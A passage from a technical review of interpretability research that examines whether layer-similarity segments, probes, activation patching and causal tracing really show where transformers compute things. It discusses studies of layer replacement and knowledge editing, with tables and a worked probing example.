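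Jacobs and colleagues also studied how training affects a network's fit to the hypothesis. They used stochastic depth, which skips each layer at random during training with a fixed probability. Higher probabilities made the layers more similar and easier to reproduce with a surrogate that has three shared layers. (They left out probabilities of 0.7 and above, where training behaved abnormally.) This links similarity to ease of replacement but doesn't show that the layers repeat an operation. Random skipping trains each layer to work with the output of several earlier ones, which probably keeps the changes between layers small, and any surrogate can easily copy small changes.

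Raptor also reconstructed untrained transformers better than trained ones. A network with random weights has no learned stages, so accurate reconstruction alone isn't evidence of them. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the segments reflect both the residual design and something that networks learn.

### Fusing each segment into one layer

Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, accept that the segments exist but dispute that they show recurrence. They argue that in a residual network, a run of different layers will also produce a bright square if each layer makes a small update along a nearly flat trajectory. The same mechanism operates in the earlier network whose layers all do equal work. On this view, sharing one layer's weights is useful for compressing a segment but doesn't explain how the segment arose.

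If the intermediate steps don't matter, one layer should be able to go straight from the start of a segment to its end. Tomar and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. They compute the cosine distance between every pair of layers and set a limit on the distance between the first and last layers of a segment. Dynamic programming finds the smallest number of segments that respects the limit. If several divisions tie, it picks the one whose worst segment has the smallest distance.
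2. For each segment, they try out every original layer, plus one made by averaging the layers' weights, and start from whichever best maps the segment's input to its output.
3. They train all the new layers together to match the original activations at the end of each segment and at the end of the network, phasing in the deeper targets gradually.

The fused network runs each new layer once, so halving the number of layers roughly halves the computation. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet for three 12-layer networks. The last column gives results for WDPruning, an existing pruning method that here keeps the first six layers, drops the rest and retrains.

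| Network | Original (%) | Raptor, six shared layers (%) | Six fused layers (%) | First six layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III | 83.1 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 82.7 |
| DINOv2 | 84.6 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 83.5 |
| DINOv3 | 85.2 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 84.1 |

Fused and repeated layers did almost equally well, so the results don't favour either account of what the original layers do. The first six layers alone, which involve no segmentation, came within 0.1 to 0.7 points of the fused network, so retraining explains most of the retained accuracy here too. Six segments in a 12-layer network average only two layers each, so they only weakly test whether a long segment is one step. With five layers, the fused version of DINOv2 fell to 82.4 percent and Raptor to 83.4, so repeated layers may become more useful as segments get longer.

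The methods differed more on a harder test. Tomar and colleagues reduced Hibou-B, a 12-layer model for microscope images of tissue, to three layers, using only prostate images for the segmentation and training. They then tested how well it detected breast cancer that had spread, using slides from an outside collection. The original model was 90.5 percent accurate, the fused version 93.6 percent, and the original's first three layers alone 65.5 percent. This is better evidence that following the segments preserves something useful, although the fused version also had different starting weights and training targets. They report no comparison with random cuts, which would show how much the boundaries contributed.

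The choice of starting layer made less difference. In the tissue models, starting from the worst candidate layer usually lowered the scores only slightly, and in several cases raised them. The fused layer's operation therefore need not come from any particular layer of the original.

The flat-trajectory account also has weaknesses. Tomar and colleagues call layers "functionally redundant" if they produce similar outputs, each from its own usual input. But those outputs are the representations after each layer, so the definition restates representational similarity and doesn't test function. Their measurements also show that in the late layers of DINOv2 and DINOv3, the update is larger than the residual stream it is added to. Such a large update can still leave the cosine similarity between layers high if it points mostly in the same direction as the stream.

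The intermediate steps seem to matter for some tasks, such as region labelling. In DINOv2, the overlap score for this task fell from 47.3 to 44.2 with Raptor and to 42.9 with fused layers. In DINOv3, it fell from 54.9 to 49.1 with Raptor and to 47.4 with fused layers. Tomar and colleagues suggest that tasks that depend on every image patch may need more of the original token-mixing steps.

### Linear maps

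An even simpler replacement is a linear map, which has no attention and so can't move information between tokens. In *TOAST*, Cannistraci, Antonelli and colleagues (2024) record the activations before and after a run of layers for 500 images and fit a linear map between them by least squares. They then train a new classifier on the output and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

In the base-size DINOv2, where the unmodified network scored 74.5 percent under this procedure, the results depended heavily on the length of the run:

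| Layers replaced | Accuracy with a linear map (%) | Accuracy with the layers deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 73.4 | 65.5 |
| Layer 7 | 73.0 | 28.8 |
| Layers 2 to 5 | 27.7 | 3.6 |

All these layers are in the first segment of Jacobs and colleagues' division. The result for layer 7 strengthens their case in one respect, because it shows that a layer in this segment can make a change the network needs. If another layer from the segment can replace layer 7, the two probably share some necessary function. But since a linear map can also replace layer 7, that function may be as simple as rescaling the activations.

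The linear map's failure over layers 2 to 5 could mean that these layers do something nonlinear that Raptor captures, but it could also be due to differences in training. Raptor was trained on the whole of ImageNet, while the linear map was fitted to 500 images and the later layers had no chance to adapt to it. When Cannistraci and colleagues made the same replacement for CIFAR-100 and then retrained the entire network, accuracy reached 89.5 percent, compared with 92.9 percent for the original network with the same retraining. The remaining layers may have learned to do some of what the replaced layers did, so this result doesn't show that the four layers were nearly linear.

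Linear maps can also replace runs of layers in language models. In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025) choose the run with the smallest cosine distance between the activations at its start and end, fit a linear map to replace it, and merge that map into the feed-forward weights of the layer before. An exhaustive search confirmed that the run chosen this way is the best one or nearly as good. Similarity worked better here than for the scattered deletions in the previous section, which suggests that it can be useful for choosing one consecutive run to replace.

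Removing a quarter of Llama 2 7B in this way preserved 92.5 percent of its average score on ten benchmarks, but the effect varied widely between them. Accuracy on a Chinese idiom test fell from 41.6 to 25.2 percent, while accuracy on a three-choice inference test stayed at 33.0 percent, which is no better than guessing. A linear map can therefore preserve most of an average score even when the layers it replaces were important for one task.

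### One segment, several replacements

Suppose a segment has three layers that act only on a feature y, multiplying it by 2, then by 8, then by ½. After each layer in turn, y is 2, 16 and 8 times its starting value. A single layer that multiplies y by 8 gives the right final state. So does a layer that doubles y and runs three times, although y is then 4 times its starting value after the second step instead of 16. Both replacements would also give the right final state for a segment that really does double y three times.

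Raptor matches every intermediate state, which should rule out the repeated doubling in the first case, but its shared layers aren't exactly the same at every step. A small network uses the step's position to rescale the layer's attention update, feed-forward update and output. In the example, a shared layer could match every state perfectly just by rescaling its output by 2, 8 and ½. The scaling mattered less in practice, raising accuracy from 72.7 to 75.2 percent in an early version with three shared layers. Joining the shared layers and training them together later added 5.7 points.

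Even layers with identical weights can perform different operations. Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, trained a network from scratch that runs one layer 12 times, with no information about which step it is on. It was 77.9 percent accurate on ImageNet, compared with 78.9 percent for an ordinary transformer of the same width and depth. The attention head that was best at locating objects was most accurate around the middle steps. Classification improved sharply only after about the sixth step and continued to improve as localisation declined.

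Byra and colleagues confirmed the difference between steps by removing 60 percent of the directions in the weight matrix that determines what information attention passes on. When they chose which directions to keep for each step separately, the network was about 54 percent accurate, compared with about 23 percent when they kept the same directions for all steps. Using each step's directions at the wrong step also did more damage than using them at the right one. The same weights therefore have different effects as their input changes, and a single shared layer can contain several stages.

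This flexibility depends on the layer's size. At half the width, the repeated layer reached only 68.1 percent, compared with 78.2 percent for the ordinary transformer. A replacement may therefore fail only because the surrogate was too small, or succeed because it was large enough to imitate several operations.

If a repeated layer, a single layer or a linear map can replace a segment with little loss, the segment is compressible for the task tested. This doesn't show which algorithm the original layers use. A linear map that works on new inputs without retraining the rest of the network gives the most specific information, because it limits how complicated the segment's useful effect can be. Success with a full transformer layer is less informative because such a layer can compute many different functions.

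A stricter test would be to disturb the activations in the same way halfway through a segment in both DINOv2 and Raptor, then compare the next few states. If Raptor has captured the original's operation, the two should respond alike, even to changes that never occurred in training. Jacobs and colleagues disturbed the activations in a larger DINOv2 model and found that later layers tended to bring them back towards their usual path, which could also hide a surrogate's mistakes.

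## What similarity can support in claims about where a computation happens

Suppose a similarity map shows a segment spanning layers 10 to 20 of a language model, and a paper concludes that the model does its reasoning there. This conclusion goes beyond the similarity scores by claiming both that these layers do the reasoning and that the other layers don't. Each claim needs its own evidence, and even experiments that change the model directly can test something other than what the paper claims.

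### What each kind of evidence supports

Apart from similarity measures, most of the other evidence about where a computation happens comes from probes, deletions and activation patching. Activation patching means running the model on two inputs, copying activations from a chosen place in the first run into the same place in the second, and measuring whether the second run's output moves towards the first's.

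| Finding about layers 10 to 20 | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Their representations are similar | The geometry changes little across these layers for these inputs | Whether the output needs anything the layers do |
| A probe can read a property from them | The information is available there | Which layer computed it, and whether later layers use it |
| Deleting them removes an ability | The output depends on these layers | Whether they perform the computation or only pass on what it needs |
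| Patching their activations transfers an answer | Information at this place is sufficient to change the answer | Which layers produced it, and whether other routes could do the same |

Deletion and patching can give different results. Suppose two layers each record whether a photograph shows an indoor scene, and a later layer outputs "indoors" if either record indicates one. Deleting one record on an indoor photograph doesn't change the answer, because the other remains. But patching one record from an indoor photograph into a run on an outdoor one does change it, so each record is sufficient for the answer "indoors" but neither is necessary. If the later layer instead outputs "indoors" only when both records indicate an indoor scene, deleting either record changes the answer, while patching only one has no effect.

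*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places such evidence on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Probe results are on the lowest rung, association, and similarity scores belong there too, since neither involves changing the model. Deletion and patching are on the second rung, intervention. The third rung concerns what would have happened on a particular input under a different intervention, which requires further assumptions about what stays fixed.

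In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. Much of this ambiguity comes from ordinary verbs such as "encodes", so it doesn't mean that half the findings are wrong. "Layers 10 to 20 encode the rule" could mean that a probe can decode the rule from those layers or that the model relies on them to apply it.

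### Readable in one layer, used in another

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) tested whether a language model acts on its conversation partner's level of expertise at the layer where a probe detects it most accurately. The probe was most accurate at layer 8, but intervening there had no effect on the output. Injecting the same difference in activations after the midpoint recovered most of the effect, which began near layer 36. The gap between these layers is large, but their exact positions are uncertain because the result comes from one model and 28 base conversations.

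A probe can also fail to narrow down the location at all. In Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, a probe distinguished two tasks perfectly at all 32 layers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) attributes this to the tasks' different vocabulary. Intervening had its largest effect at layer 5. A more restricted probe, which read only one direction, narrowed the location only to layers 0 to 15 and didn't single out layer 5.

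*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared the best layer for reading an emotion with the best layer for steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The two layers differed in all three multimodal models it tested. However, it counts a gap of five or more layers as a difference, and in a 28-layer model, two layers picked at random are at least that far apart 70 percent of the time. Noise could therefore produce such a gap if reading and steering performance barely varied across layers.

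A failed intervention doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), adding a probe's direction to the activations had no effect at any strength tested, but patching whole activations did have an effect, concentrated in particular layers. The probe had probably found a direction that correlates with the one the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reached a compatible result by splitting activations into many features and intervening on groups of them. Many of the features that a truthfulness probe used had little effect on the model's behaviour.

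### Similar models that reach different answers

The gap between available and used information also matters when comparing models. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using 800 problems, 200 each on school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The main comparisons cover the 91 pairs formed by 14 of the models.

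They recorded activations at the last token of each problem and trained a probe at each layer to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. They call the first layer where the probe beat chance the "decision". Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. They conclude that the models represent problems similarly but produce answers in different ways.

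The numbers are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The "decision" is the point where correctness becomes readable, and a model may settle on its answer earlier or later. The paper also gives CKA values of 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep ones, which are hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision. Untrained models scored higher with one another (0.864) than trained ones did (0.612), so a high score here doesn't necessarily reflect anything the models learned.

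In the same paper, CKA was 0.951 on problems where two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same answer. Similarity was also higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. At least in these models, high similarity does not indicate that two models will give the same answer.

Usama and Chang then asked whether the models share information about correctness and whether they use it. A probe trained on one model predicted another model's correctness with 66 percent accuracy. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 55 percent, but always guessing the more common outcome gave 62.9 percent, so the probe added about three points. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed 1.5 percent of answers in one test and 5.5 percent in a larger one.

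The 1.5 percent figure is very imprecise because only five problems were solved by all 14 models, which the paper lists as a limitation of the test. That gives at most 70 answers, so 1.5 percent is about one answer. The larger test used problems that at least 10 of the 14 models had solved, with 60 to 100 problems for each of eight models, and the share of changed answers ranged from 3 to 7 percent.

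Even the larger test supports only a narrow conclusion. A model can solve a problem without representing whether it will solve it, and a correctness probe may mostly detect how hard the problem looks. If so, removing that signal would not change the answer, even if the model used the rest of the shared representation heavily. Usama and Chang also assume that the information lies in a linear subspace. Their experiment is decent evidence that the models don't depend much on the directions the probe found, but it doesn't show that the similarity between models is irrelevant to their reasoning.

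### A representation with no finishing layer

Asking where a computation happens assumes that it happens in a particular place. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, looked for the layer where a model finishes representing a named entity, such as a person or a landmark. The name usually spans several tokens, so they took the activation at its last token and trained a prompt vector that makes the model write the full name from that activation alone.

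This worked best from the middle layers. Phi-2, a 32-layer model, reproduced up to about 65 percent of names exactly, compared with 9 percent of random three-token sequences. An analyst with only these results might well conclude that the middle layers assemble the entity.

Morand and colleagues compared the entity's representation with the output of every attention and feed-forward module, and no layer stood out as the main contributor. They also switched off one module at a time and measured how much the later representation changed. Outside the first layer, no single module had a noticeable effect. They conclude that there is "no clear location" where the representation is complete, and that the model builds it gradually, with a lot of redundancy.

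The second check has two weaknesses. First, switching off one module at a time can miss a function that several modules share, as with the two indoor records. Second, the researchers measured the damage by the similarity between the original and altered representations, which can stay high when a small but essential signal disappears. A harder test would be to switch off whole runs of layers and measure whether Phi-2 could still write out the name. Still, the results fit a gradual process better than a single finishing step, and a peak in a probe's accuracy doesn't distinguish the two.

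### Why causal tracing didn't find the best layer to edit

Interventions have a gap of their own between evidence and claim. Causal tracing is a form of patching that researchers use to find where a model recalls a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the researcher adds noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which in one example lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Restoring the original activations at a few neighbouring layers brings some of that probability back. The tracing effect is the share recovered:

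(p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

ROME, an editing method, changes the weights of one feed-forward module so that the model states a different fact. Its creators chose which layer to edit based on average tracing effects. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing predicts where an edit works. The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already stated correctly, and edited each fact at nine layers. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers.

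The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 percent. Average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably came from the failure at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, so a ceiling on success can't fully explain why tracing added so little.

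Tracing did best when the editing task copied its set-up, with noise on the subject and the correct answer as the target, but even then it added only about three points. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact from a layer that doesn't normally carry it. If so, tracing may correctly show where information about the fact travels without showing the best place to change the fact.

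Later work mostly agrees, with some exceptions:

- Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that one fixed layer per model usually edits nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. On one dataset, GPT-2 XL reached 98.7 percent success with a fixed layer and 100 percent with a separate choice for every fact.
- Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that the best editing layers overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, so they chose layers by measuring edits directly.
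- *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite of Hase and colleagues' result. Layers and words with larger tracing effects also gave better edits.
- *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the sentence was phrased.

Datta and colleagues found that layers chosen by tracing worked better than randomly chosen ones, so averages over many facts seem to carry some information about which layers to edit in a given model. This may be consistent with Hase and colleagues' findings, because they tested whether tracing could predict editing success for individual facts, which is harder. Datta and colleagues also propose a score that takes less computation and compares how the old and new answers would each change a layer's weights. Across datasets and editing methods on GPT-2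 XL, layers chosen with this score improved the overall editing score by an average of 1.9 percent over tracing.

Successfully editing a model at one location is weak evidence that the model normally stores the information there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that interventions on randomly chosen attention heads worked about as well as interventions on heads picked by a localization method. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar question about removing knowledge. Earlier unlearning research had often restricted changes to selected parameters without thoroughly testing whether the restriction helps.

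### Patching to find the heads, RSA to say what they represent

Similarity is more useful after an intervention has found a location that matters to the computation. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers to complete abstract patterns. Each problem gave one example sequence of arbitrary tokens that followed the rule ABA or ABB, and then the first two tokens of a new sequence. The model had to supply the third.

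They first patched activations between examples that followed different rules but ended in the same token, so any change in the answer had to come from the rule and not the token. At that token's position, the effect was concentrated in layer 1, and there in three attention heads. These heads attended from the third token of the example to the earlier token that matched it, as they would need to do to identify the rule.

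Li and Webb then used RSA to test what the heads represent. They compared the heads' outputs across many examples and found high similarity between examples with the same rule, whatever tokens they contained. If the heads had represented the tokens, the outputs would have been similar for examples that shared tokens. Li and Webb varied the rule and the tokens separately, which avoids the confounding that makes many RSA results ambiguous.

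A further intervention tested whether the model uses this information. Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third token for each rule, subtracted one average and added the other, and counted how often the model gave the answer that the opposite rule requires. The model almost never gave that answer after training on 200 examples, but always did after training on 100,000 or more. In models where each token had always played the same role in training, the rate was near zero even though accuracy on ordinary problems was near its maximum. The intervention therefore revealed a difference in how the models solve the task that accuracy didn't show.

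The evidence for the location comes from the patching. The final intervention changed every layer at once, so it shows that the model uses the rule but not that layer 1 computes it. The models are also small and the task is artificial. But RSA had a well-defined use here, deciding between two explanations of components already known to affect the answer. With a CKA map of whole layers, researchers would have had to find three heads without already knowing which components affected the answer.

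### Choosing a layer for a probe or an edit

Suppose a team wants to detect, and perhaps change, a model's belief that its user is an expert. The model has 32 layers, and its CKA map shows a segment from layer 6 to layer 25. The team picks layer 15, in the middle, reasoning that the segment's layers all contain much the same information.

That reasoning can fail without any visible change in the map. Because CKA is barely sensitive to a weak new feature, the expertise signal could first appear at layer 18 without breaking the segment, and a probe at layer 15 would find nothing. If the signal first appears at layer 8 instead, the probe can detect it, but the model may not use it until layer 28. The segment could also come from a few extreme tokens, in which case it would be weak evidence about expertise.

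The right check depends on what the team wants to do. To detect the belief, they should train probes at several layers and compare their accuracy on new conversations, including some on different subjects. No intervention is necessary if they only claim that the information is readable. To change the model's behaviour, they need to know where the signal still affects the answer, and a small patching experiment can test this:

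1. Write 50 pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's expertise, and choose an output that should differ, such as the probability of a technical term over a plain one.
2. Pick eight layers, some inside the segment and some on either side of it.
3. At each layer, copy the last token's activation from the expert prompt into the run on the novice prompt, and record how much of the difference in output this transfers.
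4. Repeat the test with activations from a different novice prompt, which should transfer little.

The main test requires no training and takes 500 runs of the model, 100 on the original prompts and 400 with patches. The control adds 400 patched runs, plus the runs needed to collect the activations used in those patches.

The whole activation also carries the model's developing answer, so patching near the end of the network will transfer the output whether or not the expertise signal still matters there. To test the signal alone, the team can change only the part that the probe reads. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, h is the novice activation and s is the expert one, the patched activation is

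h′ = h + ((s − h) · w) w

Suppose layer 12 writes the signal at the last token and layer 20 reads it. Changing only the signal will strongly affect the answer after layers 12 to 19 and have no effect at earlier or later layers. Patching the whole activation will keep working through the last layer. The range where changing the signal works therefore starts at the layer that writes it and ends just before the layer that reads it, and both layers could lie inside a single CKA segment. If patching the whole activation transfers the answer but patching the probe's direction never does, the probe has probably found a correlate of the signal the model uses, not the signal itself.

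Neither the map nor the patching results reliably identifies the best layer for editing a fact in the weights, so choosing one requires a separate trial. The team could edit 20 facts at each of six layers and test each edit on rephrased questions and on related facts that should stay the same. Datta and colleagues found that layers chosen on a small sample generally worked on new facts too. But the best layers were at different relative depths in different models, so the team should repeat the trial for each model.
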